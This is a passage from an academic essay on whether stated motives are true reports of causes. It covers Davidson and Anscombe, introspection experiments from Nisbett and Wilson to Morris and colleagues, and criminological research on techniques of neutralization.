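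H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré raised a different problem. They thought that if one thing causes another, similar causes should have similar effects, but saying that someone acted because of a threat doesn't imply that she would do the same if the circumstances recurred. There is no law that people who dislike a manager refuse promotions, and Davidson thought we could never sharpen such generalizations into one. But he denied that we need one. We can see that a rock broke a window without knowing how to predict which blows will break which windows. Davidson held that every case of cause and effect falls under some law, but that the law may use quite different concepts from the ones we use to describe the case. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, it would be silly to look for a law connecting page-5 events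 with page-13 events. Similarly, the law behind the woman's refusal might belong to neurology or physics.

This makes Davidson's causes harder to check than Weber's. Weber wanted evidence that people with a given motive usually act as that motive would lead us to expect. Davidson's claim about the woman could be true even if no other woman with her reasons would have refused. A survey of a thousand promotions would not refute his claim, though it might make it more or less likely.

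### The climber who lets go

Davidson found a problem for his own theory in "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. He had a reason to let go, and it caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally or for that reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

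Other deviant chains go wrong outside the agent. In an example Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that the death must come about roughly as the killer had reasoned it would. Even if this proposal handles the pigs, it doesn't solve the problem of the climber, where the chain goes wrong between his thought and the movement of his hand. Davidson considered adding that the climber's desire and belief must first make him want to loosen his hold. But they could produce that want in the wrong way, or the want could move his hand in the wrong way. Davidson said he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action.

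The phrase "caused it in the right way" doesn't explain much if nobody can say what the right way is. The climber example shows that step 4 gives at most part of what distinguishes the reason someone acts on. But causation could still be relevant, because if the climber's thought had nothing to do with his hand loosening, it would be even harder to say that he let go because of it.

The case also shows that someone can name the right cause and still misdescribe his motive. If the climber tells the rescuers, "I let go because I wanted to be rid of the weight," he names a real cause, but they will wrongly think he dropped his companion on purpose. An accurate report would be, "I was so horrified by what I was thinking that I lost my grip." Similarly, the woman's dislike of the manager could cause her to click "decline" by mistake, if thinking about him made her flustered enough.

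### Anscombe on knowing what one is doing

Six years before Davidson's paper, Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, denied that motives are causes. She defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. If a man is humming and someone asks him why, "I didn't know I was" rejects the question, so he wasn't humming intentionally. "No particular reason" accepts the question, even though it gives no reason. This sense of "Why?" differs from a request for evidence or for a mere cause. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, illustrates the difference with three exchanges. Someone who says the cafeteria is serving french fries "because the sign said so" gives evidence, someone who says the lights went out because a fuse blew gives a cause, and someone who says a man walked out of a lecture because he needed coffee gives the man's reason.

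Anscombe held that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing it. A man can usually say whether his knee is bent without looking or relying on a sensation such as a tingle. Similarly, the woman at her keyboard knows she is declining the job, while a colleague has to look at the screen to find out.

Some philosophers argued that reasons aren't causes because we learn about causes by observation and induction, but don't learn our own reasons that way. Davidson replied that although a person usually has no evidence about her reasons and doesn't need any, induction isn't the only way to learn that one thing caused another. Anscombe's own examples support this. She allowed that someone who jumps at a noise can know without observation that the noise made him jump. She called such causes mental causes and distinguished them from motives. So she needed some ground other than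 knowledge without observation for denying that motives are causes.

Despite her objection, Anscombe also accepted that human actions have causes, though she didn't think they were inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* explains that she thought a cause need not make its effect inevitable. She used Richard Feynman's example of a bomb wired to a Geiger counter near some radioactive material. The counter may or may not reach the reading that sets off the bomb, but if it does, the arrangement has caused the explosion.

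Anscombe explained what she meant with the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him, writing down everything he buys. Suppose tea is on the list, but the man has put coffee in his basket. According to Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, the detective corrects the mismatch by changing his list, and the shopper by changing what is in the basket. Anscombe used the example to introduce what she called practical knowledge, which she compared to the knowledge of someone who directs a building project without seeing it. He knows what the builders are doing because he gives the orders. She saw that this raised a problem about what he knows if the builders don't carry out his orders.

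The woman's remark to her husband on Sunday, "I'm going to say no, for the family," is rather like the shopper's list. If she accepts on Monday without having changed her mind, the mistake is in what she did. Her remark to her friend on Friday is more like the detective's list. If it is wrong about Monday's refusal, she has to correct the remark, because nothing she does on Friday can change the refusal. Practical knowledge therefore explains how she knows what she is doing better than it explains how she knows, days later, why she did it.

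The shopper's knowledge has limits even while he is shopping. He might write "wine, for the guests" and not realize he would have bought it even if nobody had been coming. Anscombe did not think people can settle their intentions just by stating them. She imagined a man who pumps poisoned water into a house, knowing it will kill the inhabitants, and says he was only doing his job. She also thought it absurd that a bomber could make the deaths of civilians accidental by telling himself he intended something else.

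*Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff* defends her account of practical knowledge as part of a teleological approach, on which we explain an action by the end it serves. It notes that she still rejected the causal theory in a later paper, "The Causation of Action" (1983). The teleological approach works well for much of what people do, and the climber is no problem for it, since his hand didn't loosen for the sake of anything. But the woman's refusal both gets her home by five and keeps her away from the manager. If she refused for the sake of only one of these, we need to know what made that one her end. A defender could say that she was guiding her conduct toward it, and would have acted differently if refusing hadn't served it. That may be right, but guiding one's conduct toward an end sounds like a kind of causing.

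### Having a reason and knowing which one it was

Even if Davidson is right and the woman's dislike of the manager caused her refusal, she may not be able to report this. Her statement is a report only if it depends on which reason caused her to refuse. The report view therefore needs a separate premise about her access to the process that produced the refusal, which the argument that reasons are causes doesn't provide.

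The premise is easy to miss because, as Davidson observed, people usually know what they want and believe without needing evidence. But the woman can know that she hates late nights and that she can't stand the manager without knowing which of these reasons made her refuse. Similarly, someone who gets a rash after eating prawns and peanuts knows what she ate, but she can't tell from how the rash itches which food, if either, caused it.

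The comparison may be unfair to the woman, because she was thinking when she decided and may have noticed that she made up her mind as soon as she pictured the manager's office. The causal theory allows for this kind of access but doesn't guarantee it. She might never have noticed what moved her, or she might have known on Monday and forgotten by Friday.

Davidson accepted that people can be wrong about which motive made them act. In his example, you are poisoning Charles, and you think you are doing it to save him pain. You do want to save him pain, but you also want him out of the way, and you may be wrong about which motive made you do it. Davidson thought such errors especially likely when one motive pleases you and the other doesn't. Weber had allowed for something similar when he wrote that even honest self-analysis has only a relative value. These errors are a bigger problem for Anscombe's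 account, which holds that intentional action requires knowing why one acts. Speaks argues that someone who deceives himself about why he is acting can still be acting intentionally, which seems to refute that claim.

A causal theorist can even hold that people are usually wrong about their reasons. If the poisoner is wrong about his, then on Davidson's view he is wrong about which motive caused the poisoning. His sister, who has seen how he behaves when Charles's will comes up, may know better than he does. So evidence that people often misreport their reasons counts against the access premise, but not against the claim that reasons are causes. Philosophers can't settle how often people identify their reasons correctly without experiments like the one in which Morris and colleagues compared choosers with observers.

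### What this does to Mills

Mills rejected inner springs of action, but he still needed the causal word "controlled" to say what a real motive is. Davidson's argument shows why: a vocabulary of motives can give the woman two acceptable reasons for refusing, but it can't show which one she acted on. Mills could accept all five steps and still insist that the operative cause was something she said silently to herself. Davidson's argument doesn't rule that out, because it is about what makes a reason the operative one, not whether people always have that reason in words.

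Mills's hypothesis that words influence conduct also survives. What the woman tells her friend on Friday can itself influence what she does, by changing what she believes about herself or giving her a new desire not to look like a hypocrite. Richard Moran and other philosophers go further and hold that a speaker commits herself to a reason by stating it.

Suppose she refused the job because of the manager but told her friend it was for the family. In the spring the manager leaves, and the company offers her the same job under someone she likes. She is inclined to accept until her friend asks, "But what about the children?" She declines again. If the question made her care more about her evenings at home, and she declined for that reason, "for the family" is now true. If she just couldn't face admitting that her first refusal hadn't been about the children, the explanation is false again,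 even though giving it the first time helped cause the second refusal.

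## How accurately people report what moved them

If reasons are causes, a woman who says she refused a promotion for her family is making a causal claim about herself, and other people can try to check it. Psychologists have mostly tested such claims about smaller decisions. They arrange for something to influence a choice, ask people why they chose as they did, and see whether the answers mention that influence.

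### Stockings, cords and detergent

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which is the basis for Bortolotti's three shoppers. Interviewers posing as market researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

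Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They guessed that shoppers look from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen everything.

The experiment doesn't show which shoppers the position influenced. Even if position had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 would have picked the right-hand pair, so some of the shoppers who denied its influence were probably correct. Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that some shoppers may have denied it to avoid looking foolish.

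An older experiment is harder to explain away. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. They easily found some solutions, such as lengthening one with an extension cord, but Maier kept asking for another. When they were stuck, he walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum, and caught it while holding the other.

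Most people told Maier that the idea had just dawned on them. A psychology professor said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord, and some of these may have been guessing. Maier had also tried twirling a weight on a cord as a hint, which turned out to be useless. Everyone who saw this hint before the real one credited it and denied that the real one had helped. A weight on a cord looks more like the solution than a moving cord does, so it is a more plausible explanation.

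In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own small studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent." Learning the pair "ocean-moon" was meant to make them think of Tide. Across eight such pairs, learning the words doubled the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Such an explanation could have been right for about half of those who gave the expected answers, because they would have given the same answers without the word pairs.

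People also reported influences that weren't there. In one study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86 percent of those who had read it said it made the passage more moving.

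We can't infer from these studies how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong. They reported that most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and that many of the things they expected to be irrelevant mattered. They were no better at predicting the influences than the participants were at reporting them.

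### The onlooker's guess

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people usually explain their own behaviour by asking what would plausibly cause someone to act that way, rather than by looking inward, and that their culture supplies most of the answers. In their example, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may just be applying the general theory that people enjoy parties when they like the guests. He uses private information only to check that his six worst enemies weren't there.

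People can still be right about what influenced them under this proposal. If a stranger hits you and walks away, you will correctly say that you dislike him because he hit you, but anyone who saw it could say the same. Nisbett and Wilson therefore predicted that people would be right about an influence on them when it is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise, and that observers would be as accurate as the people themselves in both cases.

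Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a fictitious job application. Women read a long file on an applicant for a post as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five factors: whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had excellent grades, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and said how much each factor had influenced each judgment. Observers, who never saw the file, said how such factors would influence them.

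| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation between readers' and observers' answers | Correlation between readers' answers and the actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic to clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows that good grades count. The observers were just as accurate about intelligence, with a correlation of 0.98.

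Nisbett and Wilson therefore argued that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Psychologists had previously treated a correct report as proof of awareness. Morris and colleagues later used this test of privileged access on choices of homes and films, and researchers now apply versions of it to language models.

The test is better at establishing access than at ruling it out. A woman and her friend may both know that it's raining because she looked out of the window and he heard the forecast, so their agreement doesn't show that she didn't look. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a shared source. The readers' answers about likability closely matched the observers' but bore little relation to what had influenced the readers, which is hard to explain if the readers were looking inward and the observers were guessing.

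Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and had used inappropriate statistical tests in several studies. Smith and Miller reanalysed the data from the job application and found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes. They recommended that researchers ask under what conditions people have this access, rather than whether they have it.

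Both sides could find support in the same data partly because each correlation compares averages for just five factors. Those averages can't show whether the readers who thought the spilled coffee mattered were the ones it had influenced. But someone with access to her own mind should know whether it influenced her, and an observer should not. The readers also couldn't compare their reactions with how they would have reacted to the same file without the coffee.

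Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively, and that Nisbett and Wilson's own data could reflect demand characteristics, meaning cues that tell participants what an experimenter expects. If a psychologist shows you a paragraph about a messy crib and asks how it affected you, you may well assume that it was supposed to affect you. An observer who hears about the study can make the same assumption. Participants and observers could therefore give similar answers because they make the same guesses about the experimenter, rather than because they share theories about the mind. Nisbett and Wilson had admitted that this might explain some of the influences people wrongly reported, but it explains the stockings result poorly, because people were asked directly about position and still said it had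 no effect.

### A decision and what lies behind it

Philosophers have also questioned whether the shoppers were wrong about anything they could have observed in themselves. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process. On this view, a shopper should be able to observe herself comparing the fabrics and settling on one, but she can't be expected to observe what caused the process to go as it did. The article also argues that sceptics mistake reasoning and looking back for introspection. If a shopper works out an explanation after the interviewer asks for one, her mistake is weak evidence of how well she could observe herself deciding.

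This is a fair complaint about the broad claim that introspection is untrustworthy, but it does less to defend stated motives. If Davidson is right, a shopper who says "I chose them because they were the sheerest" is claiming that this consideration moved her, as well as describing her thoughts. She can be wrong about what moved her even if she remembers every thought she had.

Whether she was wrong depends on how position influenced her. Perhaps looking at the right-hand pair last made it seem sheerer to her. If so, she did choose it for its apparent sheerness. Or perhaps she reached the end of the row, felt ready to choose, and found something to admire in the pair in front of her. In that case, sheerness didn't affect her choice. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, since in both she chooses the same pair and gives the same answer. It would have helped to ask people to rate the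 sheerness of each pair before asking them to choose.

### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, defended a narrower kind of self-report, in which people say what they are thinking while they work on a problem. They thought this was much more reliable than explaining yourself later, and that psychologists had lumped very different kinds of report together as introspection.

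Their argument depends on a simple model of memory. Information that a person is attending to stays briefly in short-term memory, which has room for only a few familiar items, perhaps four. She can report what is there directly. Some of it also passes into long-term memory, but when she tries to retrieve it later, she may fail or retrieve the wrong thing. Whatever she never attended to isn't in either place, so if someone asks about it, she has to infer an answer.

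Suppose someone multiplies 17 by 45 in her head. Along the way she works out that 7 times 45 is 315, and she can report that step. But if she adds 3 and 4, the answer comes straight from memory, with no intermediate steps to report. Practice has a similar effect on longer tasks, because steps that once required attention become automatic. A new driver could tell you when she decided to change gear, but after ten years she may not be able to.

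Ericsson and Simon used this model to reinterpret Maier's experiment. They pointed out that the people who failed to mention the swinging cord had described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step reported the hint. If seeing the cord swing led directly to recognizing the solution, there may have been nothing in between to remember. This explains well why people left the hint out, but not why some credited the useless one. Those people were probably inferring what had helped them, as Nisbett and Wilson thought.

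The model also implies that the wording of a question matters. A person asked "Did you use X as a subgoal?" (a step towards the solution) can say yes without remembering anything. If she mentions X unprompted while describing what she did, that is stronger evidence that she remembers it. Similarly, a friend learns less by asking the woman "Was it because of the manager?" than by hearing her bring him up herself.

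But Ericsson and Simon offered little support for stated motives. They noted that people may often lack direct access, or any access, to the reasons for their behaviour. They also accepted Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people explaining their motives afterwards did no better than observers. Their defence applies to the woman who mutters "I can't work for that man" while typing her refusal, but it applies to her explanation on Friday only if she is remembering what she muttered.

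Thinking aloud can itself change people's thinking. Ericsson and Simon held that it would slow people down slightly but not change the course of their thoughts, provided that they only said what was already on their minds and the task didn't overload their short-term memory. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested this with 24 students, who solved anagrams, completed visual patterns, added three three-digit numbers in their heads, and chose the more valuable of two gambles. One pair of gambles offered a 32 percent chance of $6.90 and a 54 percent chance of $4.30, worth about $2.21 and $2.32 on average.

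Thinking aloud lowered accuracy at addition by 14 percentage points and raised it by 20 points for the gambles. It had no significant effect on accuracy for the anagrams or the visual patterns, although the anagrams took 44 percent longer. Ericsson and Simon's theory correctly predicted that thinking aloud could affect addition, because people have to keep several numbers in mind. But it also predicted no effect on the gambles, and if any other task was affected, it should have been the visual patterns, which people have to translate into words. Only six students did each task under each condition, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

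Russo and colleagues suggested that people worked harder on the gambles because someone would hear their mistakes. Choosing the better gamble requires tedious multiplication, and people are tempted to take a shortcut when nobody is listening. If they are right, the students could have described their thinking accurately even though speaking aloud changed how they thought.

Reports collected immediately afterwards had different faults. Students who saw only their own answer as a reminder made fewer statements than students who had thought aloud, 25 percent fewer for addition and 74 percent fewer for the visual patterns. Students who saw the original addition problem again made more, an average of 13.3 statements compared with 10.1 for those who had thought aloud. Someone who sees a sum again can redo it and describe steps she didn't take the first time. Russo and colleagues concluded that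 later reports contain a good deal of fabrication. However, they compared these reports with what other students said aloud, which may have been incomplete, so some of the extra statements could be genuine memories.

### Explaining the wrong face

A 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues shows how much people can reconstruct their reasons, even immediately after a choice. Each of 120 people judged fifteen pairs of photographs of women, and the experimenter swapped the faces on three of the trials.

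People caught about one in eight of the swaps at the time. The figure rises to about one in four if it includes swaps that people later said they had suspected. One man who missed a swap said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had originally picked wasn't wearing any.

The man's mention of earrings is stronger evidence that people misreport their motives than the shoppers' mention of sheerness. A shopper may have been right that sheerness moved her, since we don't know how position affected her choice. But the earrings weren't in the photograph the man chose, so they can't have been his reason for choosing it. He must have made up the explanation after seeing the second photograph.

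But the swap had misled him about which face he had chosen, and he might not have made up a reason if he had been shown the right photograph. Some participants' explanations fitted the face they had chosen better than the one in front of them, which suggests that those explanations still included part of their real reason.

### A hundred choices between homes

The experiments described so far compare people's answers with a single influence that the experimenter controls. Morris and colleagues instead examined everything in front of the chooser, in five studies that included 1,144 people after exclusions. Two studies tested people choosing homes to rent, one tested people choosing films, and two tested the observers.

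In the simplest version of their model, a home's value is the sum of its scores on the different attributes, each multiplied by how much the person cares about that attribute. Suppose a woman gives size a weight of 0.75, gives the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.8 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.3 and 0.9. To her, A is worth 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.64, and B is worth 0.405. People aren't perfectly consistent, so the model turns the difference into a probability:

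P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

Here V_A and V_B are the values of the two homes, and β measures how reliably she picks the home she values more. If β is 4, she will choose A about 72 percent of the time. The researchers worked backward from her choices to find the weights that best explained them.

Morris and colleagues also allowed for shortcuts, such as looking at just one attribute, giving equal weight to everything one cares about, or noticing only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. Only 40 percent of their participants weighed everything carefully, though earlier studies had assumed that everyone does. A person who truthfully says "I just went by the rent" would seem mistaken about how she chose to a researcher whose model doesn't allow for shortcuts. When the team ran their analysis on artificial choices with known weights and shortcuts, it recovered the weights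 almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts for more than 80 percent of the simulated choosers.

The correlation between the weights people reported and the weights fitted to their choices averaged 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. A high correlation means that a person knew which attributes mattered more to her, but it would still be high if she overstated all of them. So the researchers also measured the gap between each reported and fitted weight. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap averaged 0.12 to 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films.

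People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Even though the researchers had described each shortcut to them in detail, only 35 to 47 percent correctly identified exactly which ones they had used, compared with about 17 percent by chance.

The task was easy for many people. About half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so they could get a nearly perfect score just by naming it. But when the researchers left these people out, the average correlations fell only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Removing the attributes that people said they had ignored also made little difference.

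The choosers did better than the observers, even though only the observers were paid a bonus for accuracy. The choosers' average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the observers averaged about 0.63 and 0.32. Observers can therefore learn a lot about why someone chose a home by watching her choose, but she usually knows more about her reasons than they do.

This passes the test that Nisbett and Wilson set for awareness, but they had already answered this objection. They accepted that people know private facts about themselves, including what they were paying attention to and how they have reacted to similar things in the past, and denied only that people can observe the process that turns these into a choice. On this view, a woman who remembers looking mainly at the rent remembers where her attention went and infers how that led to her decision.

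Morris and colleagues can rule out some versions of this answer. People with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate than others, so the choosers weren't relying on what they knew from past decisions. Nor were they relying on beliefs common among people like themselves, since observers of a similar age and background did no better than other observers. It is harder to rule out that the choosers remembered what they had attended to, but that may not matter much to someone who wants to know why the woman refused the promotion. If she knows she was thinking mostly about the manager, and what she thinks about is usually what moves her, her statement can be a good report even if she never observed the last step.

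The results surprised other researchers. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their average prediction was 0.44, only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The experts underestimated how well people know what they care about, but they were almost exactly right about how many people would identify their method.

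Even so, the conditions were unusually favourable for accurate reporting. The researchers listed nine attributes in a table, made people wait seven seconds before each choice, and told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to describe it later. Few people pay that kind of attention when choosing a home. A real visit to a flat also involves influences that aren't listed in a table, such as the smell of the stairs and the agent's manner. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of influences like these, and that in social choices people may not want to know or admit what influenced them.

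Accuracy also varied widely between individuals, from near perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation is noise, because each person's correlation was calculated from only nine attributes. None of the traits the researchers measured reliably predicted accuracy, including how much insight people thought they had into themselves. So the woman's confidence that she knows her own mind gives her friend little reason to believe her.

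### What people notice, when someone asks, and what they ask about

These results are compatible because the shoppers and the people choosing homes were answering very different questions about why they acted, and people can be better at answering some of these questions than others.

People choosing a home had to read the rent and the size to choose at all, whereas shoppers had no reason to think about the order of the stockings. But people can notice something without considering that it bears on their answer, as Maier's participants did when they saw the cord moving and the students did when they remembered "ocean-moon" perfectly well. The woman probably noticed that the offer arrived late on a Monday afternoon, but if the time of day influenced her, she is unlikely to know it, because she wasn't treating it as a reason for or against the job.

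Delay also causes errors, but not all of them. The interviewers questioned the shoppers on the spot, and the shoppers were still wrong about the effect of position. Delay matters mainly when a person had a relevant thought and has since forgotten it. By Friday the woman may remember only that she refused and that she has children, which an onlooker would also know.

The biggest difference is between asking people for their reasons and asking them for every cause of what they did. Morris and colleagues randomized which home appeared on which side and excluded choosers who picked the same side more than 80 percent of the time, but they did not ask the rest whether the side had influenced them. A participant might have accurately reported how much she cared about size without knowing that she slightly favoured homes on the right. If she denied that position mattered, she would be as mistaken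 as the shoppers were.

Sometimes a hidden cause works by giving people a reason. Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same teacher, who spoke with a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one and cold and rigid in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. The students who disliked him said his accent was partly to blame, but the comparison suggests that they disliked the accent because they disliked him. A student might sincerely say she avoided his class because of his accent, and the accent might really have put her off, but she would be wrong about why it irritated her.

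Something similar could have happened to the woman. If she already disliked the manager, the late hours may have seemed worse than they would have under someone else. She could then truthfully say that she refused because of the hours, and her friend could be right that the manager was the reason.

Morris and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate the two kinds of knowledge. Subtle visual cues can change how much weight people give different attributes, in ways that would be hard to predict. If people exposed to such a cue reported their new weights accurately, they could hardly be relying on general theories about how people choose homes. They might still not know that the cue had changed them.

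## Whether an acceptable reason makes an act more likely

Mills hypothesized that the reasons a social circle accepts help to determine what its members do. Suppose two employees could each add a dinner with friends to an expense claim. They need the money equally and run the same risk of being caught. One can tell himself that the company never pays him for overtime, while the other can't think of a justification. If Mills was right, the first is more likely to claim for the dinner.

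What counts as having a reason available is less obvious. The second employee may know that his colleagues talk about unpaid overtime but find the excuse feeble. Or he may find it convincing but never have thought of using it. Researchers have mostly measured whether people accept an excuse, which they can do with a questionnaire, rather than whether people had it in mind when they acted. Mills was mainly interested in reasons that satisfy other people, whereas the criminologists who took up the question cared more about whether an excuse lets an offender keep a good opinion of himself.

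### Excuses that come first

Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, proposed that young people become delinquent by learning excuses for breaking rules they believe in. They didn't cite Mills. They rejected the idea that delinquents belong to a subculture that inverts respectable values. They would expect a boy who thought stealing was right to be indignant when the police caught him, but many delinquents seem ashamed. Delinquents often admire honest people. They also have rules about whom they may rob, such as not stealing from friends, which suggests that they see something wrong with stealing. Sykes and Matza admitted that much of the evidence about shame came from clinicians and the impressions of people who worked with young offenders.

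Their own explanation starts from the exceptions to moral rules. A soldier may kill an enemy in battle but not a prisoner, and criminal law accepts defences such as insanity and self-defence. Sykes and Matza thought that delinquents extend these defences to cases where neither the law nor most people would accept them. They called the extended defences techniques of neutralization and sorted them into five types. A boy who has stolen a jacket could use them as follows.

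| Technique | Sykes and Matza's slogan | What the boy might say |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "I didn't mean it." | My friends dragged me into it. |
| Denial of injury | "I didn't really hurt anybody." | The shop can afford it. |
| Denial of the victim | "They had it coming to them." | The owner cheats his customers. |
| Condemnation of the condemners | "Everybody's picking on me." | The police are more crooked than I am. |
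| Appeal to higher loyalties | "I didn't do it for myself." | My brother had nothing to wear. |

Most people would expect the boy to make these excuses afterwards, to escape blame. Sykes and Matza thought there was reason to believe that such excuses also come before the offence and make it possible. If the boy has already decided that the shop can afford the loss, he expects to feel less guilty, so guilt does less to stop him.

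Matza and Sykes wrote in 1961 that neutralization explains how an impulse to offend turns into action, not what makes delinquency attractive. An excuse should therefore make no difference to whether a boy steals a jacket if he doesn't want it or would feel no guilt about taking it. Robert Agnew worked out these limits in a 1994 paper, and 井出 (2006) quotes his list of conditions in *Techniques of Neutralization*. According to Agnew, an excuse is most likely to lead to delinquency among people who think it fits their situation, disapprove of delinquency to some degree, have an opportunity to offend, and badly want to.

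Early tests of the theory gave conflicting results. Michael Hindelang concluded in 1970 that delinquents had no moral inhibitions and so nothing to neutralize. Richard Ball found in 1977 that accepting excuses was associated with delinquency among boys but not among girls. In a 1971 study, he and Robert Lilly compared sixth graders from a partly rural county with high school boys from an urban area where delinquency was common. The younger children accepted more excuses, although the older boys were more delinquent. This counts less against the theory than it seems to, because a child of eleven can accept excuses for things he has neither the wish nor the opportunity to do.

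A single survey also measures people's opinions after the offences those opinions are supposed to have caused, because it asks which excuses they accept now and which offences they have committed in the past.

### Following the same teenagers

Minor (1981), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, dealt with this problem by surveying 478 students twice and comparing the excuses they accepted at first with what they reported doing later. He asked about minor misconduct, including marijuana use, fighting, being drunk and disorderly, and sex outside marriage. He also took account of how wrong the students thought each act was. Otherwise, a student who sees nothing wrong with marijuana, and therefore both smokes it and accepts every excuse for it, would look like evidence for the theory.

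For several kinds of misconduct, students who accepted more excuses were more likely to commit it later. Minor also allowed for the students' moral views and past behaviour. According to his summary, which 井出 reproduces, the link then held mainly among students who disapproved of the act. The theory predicts this, since only they would have guilt to neutralize. But the link also held mainly among students who had already committed the act, and Minor had expected the opposite.

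Agnew studied violence using the National Youth Survey, which began in 1977 with a national sample of Americans aged 11 to 17. He used the second and third waves, conducted a year apart with 1,655 and 1,626 participants. Four questions measured whether participants thought violence was justified in particular situations, mostly on the grounds that the victim deserved it. Few approved of violence in general or were indifferent to it, but a large share accepted it in some of these situations. Agnew's analysis suggested that accepting such justifications contributed to later violence, especially among those who disapproved of violence and had delinquent friends.

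Both studies found that excuses mattered most to people who thought the act was wrong. This is the best evidence for the theory in the panel studies. If some boys fought and agreed with excuses for fighting just because they were badly behaved, the two should go together whatever the boys thought of violence in general. But the finding could also have another explanation. If nearly everyone who approves of violence also accepts the excuses for it, too few will reject the excuses to allow a good comparison, and researchers will struggle to find an effect among those who approve even if there is one.

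It is also unclear whether Agnew's questions measured excuses. Suppose a girl thinks it is wrong to hit people unless they hit you first. She may not be neutralizing a rule against violence when she hits back, because her rule already contains the exception, much as the law does. She expects no guilt, and her belief makes her more likely to hit someone in the way that any moral belief might influence what a person does. The difference between an excuse and a moral belief wouldn't have mattered to Mills, because either can provide an acceptable reason. But it matters to Sykes and Matza's theory, which is about how people get around rules they believe in.

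Researchers who want to know whether excuses lead to offences or offences lead to excuses can fit two equations to the same panel:

D₂ = a·D₁ + b·N₁ + error

N₂ = c·N₁ + d·D₁ + error

Here D is how much someone offends, N is how readily they accept excuses, and the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the first and second surveys. The coefficient b measures how strongly accepting excuses at the first survey predicts offending at the second, among people who had offended equally at the first. The coefficient d measures how strongly offending at the first survey predicts accepting excuses at the second, among people who had accepted excuses equally at the first. If both variables are on the same standard scale and d is larger than b, offending predicts later acceptance of excuses better than acceptance of excuses predicts later offending.

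Rebellon, Manasse and colleagues (2014), in *Rationalizing Delinquency*, made this kind of comparison with data on 626 participants in the New Hampshire Youth Study. They found qualified support for influence in both directions, but behaviour affected attitudes much more than attitudes affected behaviour. They measured attitudes toward delinquency, which aren't quite the same as excuses. A girl who has shoplifted a few times may come to think it isn't so bad without having an excuse for it. Still, the result is roughly what we would expect if people mostly justify themselves afterwards.

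The comparison may understate the effect of excuses, because the two effects could last for different lengths of time. An excuse might matter in the minute before a boy picks up the jacket and be forgotten by the weekend, whereas having stolen it could change his view of stealing for years. Surveys taken far apart will detect the second effect more easily.

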